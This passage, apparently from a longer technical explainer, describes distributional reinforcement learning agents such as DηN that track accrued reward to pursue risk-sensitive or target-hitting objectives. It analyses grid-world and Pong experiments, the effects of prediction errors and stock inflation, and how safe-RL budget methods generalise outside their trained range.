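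Relabelling for accrued reward needs the same two conditions. A gambler who can bet only the capital in hand violates the first, because a recorded bet of 10 is impossible with 5 in hand. Relabelling also cannot supply data on actions that the agent never tried, so if every recorded run takes the sure 4 at B, the data contains nothing about the gamble at any level of y.

### The DηN agent

Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent, DηN (Deep η-Networks), to test their theory with neural networks. It extends QR-DQN, an algorithm that predicts the distribution of future return for each action instead of only its mean.

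DηN receives the state as an image and the stock w as a number. It passes the image through a vision network and the stock through a single linear layer, then adds the two results before further processing. For each action, it outputs quantiles of the future discounted return, 128 in the grid experiments and 100 in the Atari game Pong.

To choose an action, the agent adds the stock to each predicted quantile, applies U to each sum and averages the results. It takes the action with the highest average, breaking ties at random. Suppose the network predicts four quantiles for each action at B: 4, 4, 4 and 4 for the sure reward, and 0, 0, 10 and 10 for the gamble. With the square-root utility, the averages equal the expected utilities in the original example, so the agent uses the same predictions to take the sure 4 at a stock of 0 and to gamble at a stock of 16.

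To train the network, the agent takes a transition with reward r, computes the next stock (w + r)/γ, and finds the best action there by the same rule. It multiplies that action's quantiles by γ and adds r to get targets for the quantiles of the original action. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the targets, which keeps them from shifting abruptly. The loss pushes each output towards its own quantile. For the 90% quantile, for example, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount.

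Predicting returns instead of utilities helps at high levels of y, because the network's errors are in units of reward and the agent applies U afterwards. If every quantile is correct to within 0.3, the agent chooses correctly in every row of the table above, since the gamble's advantage is at least 0.70. Nothing follows the choice at B, so the correct quantiles there do not depend on the stock.

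Earlier in a run, the quantiles of the future return do depend on the stock, and they can jump as it changes. Just before the agent reaches B, its future return is a certain 4 if its stock is slightly below 2.25, and either 0 or 10 if its stock is slightly above. The return distribution is therefore discontinuous at 2.25, even though the optimal value is continuous there. A network that smooths over the jump might predict a return of 2 or 7, halfway between the two sets of quantiles. At a stock of 2.25, this prediction has an expected utility of 2.55, higher than the 2.50 that either actual option provides.

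### Hitting targets on a grid

The first experiments of Ávila Pires and colleagues used 4 × 4 grids, where the agent could move in four directions or stay still. Training runs lasted at most 16 steps, and γ was 0.997 unless stated otherwise. Each run began with a stock drawn at random from between −10 and 10. The researchers call this essential because it made the data varied enough for one agent to handle many starting stocks. They trained 30 agents independently and tested each for 200 episodes at every setting.

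In one grid, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another any number of times. Its utility was −|x| and its starting stock was minus the target, as in the apple example. The table also gives the discounted value of a simple plan for each target, assuming the agent takes the shortest routes.

| Target | DηN's average return | Simple plan | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
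| 7.00 | 6.95 | Four 2s, then one −1 | 6.95 |
| 5.00 | 4.98 | Three 2s, then one −1 | 4.98 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | Two 2s, then one −1 | 3.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | One 2, then one −1 | 1.01 |
| −2.00 | −1.85 | Two −1s | −1.99 |
| −4.00 | −3.96 | Four −1s | −3.96 |
| −6.00 | −5.92 | Six −1s | −5.92 |
| −8.00 | −7.87 | Eight −1s | −7.87 |

Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the misses to both discounting and approximation by the network. The last column suggests that discounting explains nearly all of them, because the averages match the simple plans to two decimals in every row except the one for the target of −2. In that row, the average and its error are what one would expect if two of the 30 agents collected nothing and the rest followed the plan. Each agent was also given a return it had just produced as its new target, and none missed by more than about 0.03.

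In a similar grid with γ = 0.5 and no negative reward, an agent can hit a target by waiting. If the target is 0.25 and the only reward is 2, the stock starts at −0.25 and doubles with every step that brings no reward. After three such steps it is −2, and collecting the reward brings it to 0. DηN hit all five targets in this grid, which ranged from 0.06 to 1.00, to two decimals.

### Ties and inflated stocks

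The results were less reliable when the agent had to choose its own starting stock, as it does for CVaR. DηN compares 256 evenly spaced candidate stocks between −10 and 10 and picks the one with the best predicted objective.

In the risk-averse test, a safe corner gave a reward of 1 and a risky corner gave 3, but a cell on the way to the risky corner took away 2 half the time. DηN usually went to the safe corner when it averaged over only the worst small fraction of outcomes, and took the risk more often as that fraction grew. The test left little room for error because, after discounting, the safe corner was worth 0.994 and the bad outcome on the risky route 0.988, a difference of less than a tenth of the spacing between candidate stocks.

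Some runs ended with a return of 0, which is never optimal here. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace these runs to prediction errors. If the network wrongly predicts that every action will meet the threshold, all actions tie and the agent moves at random. Each step without reward divides its negative stock by γ, making it more negative, until no future return can make up the difference.

With γ = 0.997, this inflation is only about 5% over 16 steps, but an agent that starts with a stock of −0.98 still falls short if it enters the safe corner on its eighth step or later. With γ = 0.9, the stock would grow more than fivefold in 16 steps. An agent with exact predictions would have no reason to act at random even if its stock were beyond recovery, because every further reward would still reduce the shortfall. The aimless behaviour must therefore come from errors in the network.

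Inflation can occur without CVaR. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) trains agents to keep their costs within a budget, and it also divides the remaining budget by γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 grows to 27 after 100 steps without costs, so an agent can leave the range of its starting budgets just by waiting.

Another test had the agent maximize its average return over the best outcomes, an objective that favors risk-seeking. The agent could move only right or down. The safest paths had a return of about 2.99, while the riskiest, with three uncertain rewards of 1.5 in a row, averaged 2.24. When the objective covered nearly all outcomes, the agent should have been almost risk-neutral and taken a safe path, but its average return was only 2.6, about halfway between the two. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to errors in choosing the starting stock. This is plausible because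 the utility is flat below the threshold. An agent that wrongly sets its threshold at 3 gets no utility from a safe path, so it does better to take a risky one.

At the other extreme, when the objective counted only the best 1% of outcomes, the agent took the riskiest path and got the maximum return about one time in eight, as it should. It got nothing in only about 3% of runs, although three uncertain rewards in a row all fail one time in eight. Ávila Pires and colleagues explain that after one failure the maximum is out of reach, so all actions tie and the agent moves at random, which often takes it to a sure reward. They nevertheless present the result as the agent adapting to bad luck. If the agent had broken ties by continuing downwards, it would have ended with nothing four times as often.

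Errors also matter more when the objective gives a large weight to one term. In the last grid test, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a floor, and each unit of shortfall counted as much as 50 steps. With a floor of −6, the best plan was a three-step route that lost 5.98 in reward. The agent averaged 4.93 steps because it usually took a five-step route that lost no reward. An error of 0.04 in the predicted shortfall is enough to explain this, since 50 × 0.04 = 2 steps, which is all the short route saves. With a floor of −7, the agent had more slack and averaged 3.40 steps. Raising the weight from 50 to 500 should barely have changed its behaviour, but its average rose to 5.97 steps.

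### Choosing the score in Pong

Pong is a harder test because the agent must learn from screen images and play against an opponent. It gains 1 for each point it wins and loses 1 for each point it concedes. Ávila Pires and colleagues again used the utility −|x|, so the agent had to aim for a particular discounted score, conceding points on purpose if the target was negative. They cut each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. At 15 decisions per second, a point after 25 seconds is discounted to about 0.32 and a point after a minute to 0.07, so later play would hardly have affected the result.

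The agent drew its starting stock from between −9 and 9, but this gave little variety in stock later in the 375-step game. One likely reason is that an agent that plays well brings its stock close to zero wherever it started. The researchers therefore relabelled the data, which they call stock editing. Before each update, the learner drew a new stock for the first transition of each 19-transition training sequence and recalculated the later stocks from the recorded rewards. The researchers could not reproduce their results without stock editing.

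The table gives averages over 12 independently trained agents.

| Target | Average discounted score | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

A single network came close to every target except 4. Ávila Pires and colleagues conjecture that it missed 4 because the data was varied but unbalanced. Although stock editing can assign any stock to a recorded sequence, it cannot turn mediocre play into play that scores 4.

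The limit may instead come from the game. To reach a discounted score of 4 in 25 seconds, an agent must win a point about every 3.3 seconds from the start and concede none. The average of 2.26 corresponds to a point about every 5.3 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for that average is only 2.22 to 2.28, which would be consistent with a limit on how fast any player can score. If there is such a limit, more balanced data would not help. Conceding points takes less time than winning them, which could explain why the agents reached −4.

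### Tests outside the trained range

All of these tests used starting stocks inside the trained range, between −7 and 8 on the target grid and between −4 and 4 in Pong. They show that DηN can handle levels between those it has seen, but not that it can handle levels outside that range. Inflation could still carry the stock out of range during a game. In Pong, a stock of −4 reaches −9 after 18 seconds without a point.

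Moghimi and colleagues' agent, RIGOR, relies on the network at unfamiliar levels when it chooses its starting stock. It chooses from a grid that covers the full range of returns but collects data only from the stock it has chosen, so most of the values it compares belong to starting stocks from which it has little or no recent experience. If the network's value for one of these is too high, the agent tries it and the new data corrects the error, but the agent may never try the best stock if the network's value for it is too low.

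Apparently no one has published a test of a reward-tracking agent that starts with accrued reward outside the range it was trained on. The closest test comes from safety research, where agents track accumulated cost instead of reward. In *Saute RL* (2022), the state includes the remaining safety budget, so the designer can set a different starting budget after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 produced some outlying runs when tested with budgets of 40 and 80. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the safety limits better.

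The budget of 80 tested the agent outside its trained range. The budget of 40 was a weaker test, because an agent that starts with 60 may reach 40 as its budget falls, though not in its starting state. Random budgets solved the problem by widening the trained range to include both test budgets, much as random starting stocks did for DηN.

Drawing levels uniformly may not be the best way to cover the range. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) recommends changing the starting budget as training progresses. It gives two algorithms, a standard feedback controller and one that uses Q-learning, which adjust the budget automatically to try to improve performance and reduce violations during training. A similar schedule could start more runs at stocks where an agent still does badly, such as those for high scores in Pong.

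An agent can also act for the wrong level because it does not know its own y. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that such an agent still needs its rewards after training, or a model that predicts them. It discusses a proposal by Vamplew and colleagues to track expected rewards instead of actual ones, which was made for agents that maximize the utility of the expected return. The proposal does not carry over to agents that maximize expected utility. In the two-step example, a model of expected rewards would put y at 8 whatever the coin's outcome. The square-root agent would then always gamble, and its expected utility would fall from 3.275 to 3.065, below the 3.236 it would get by ignoring y and always taking the sure 4.
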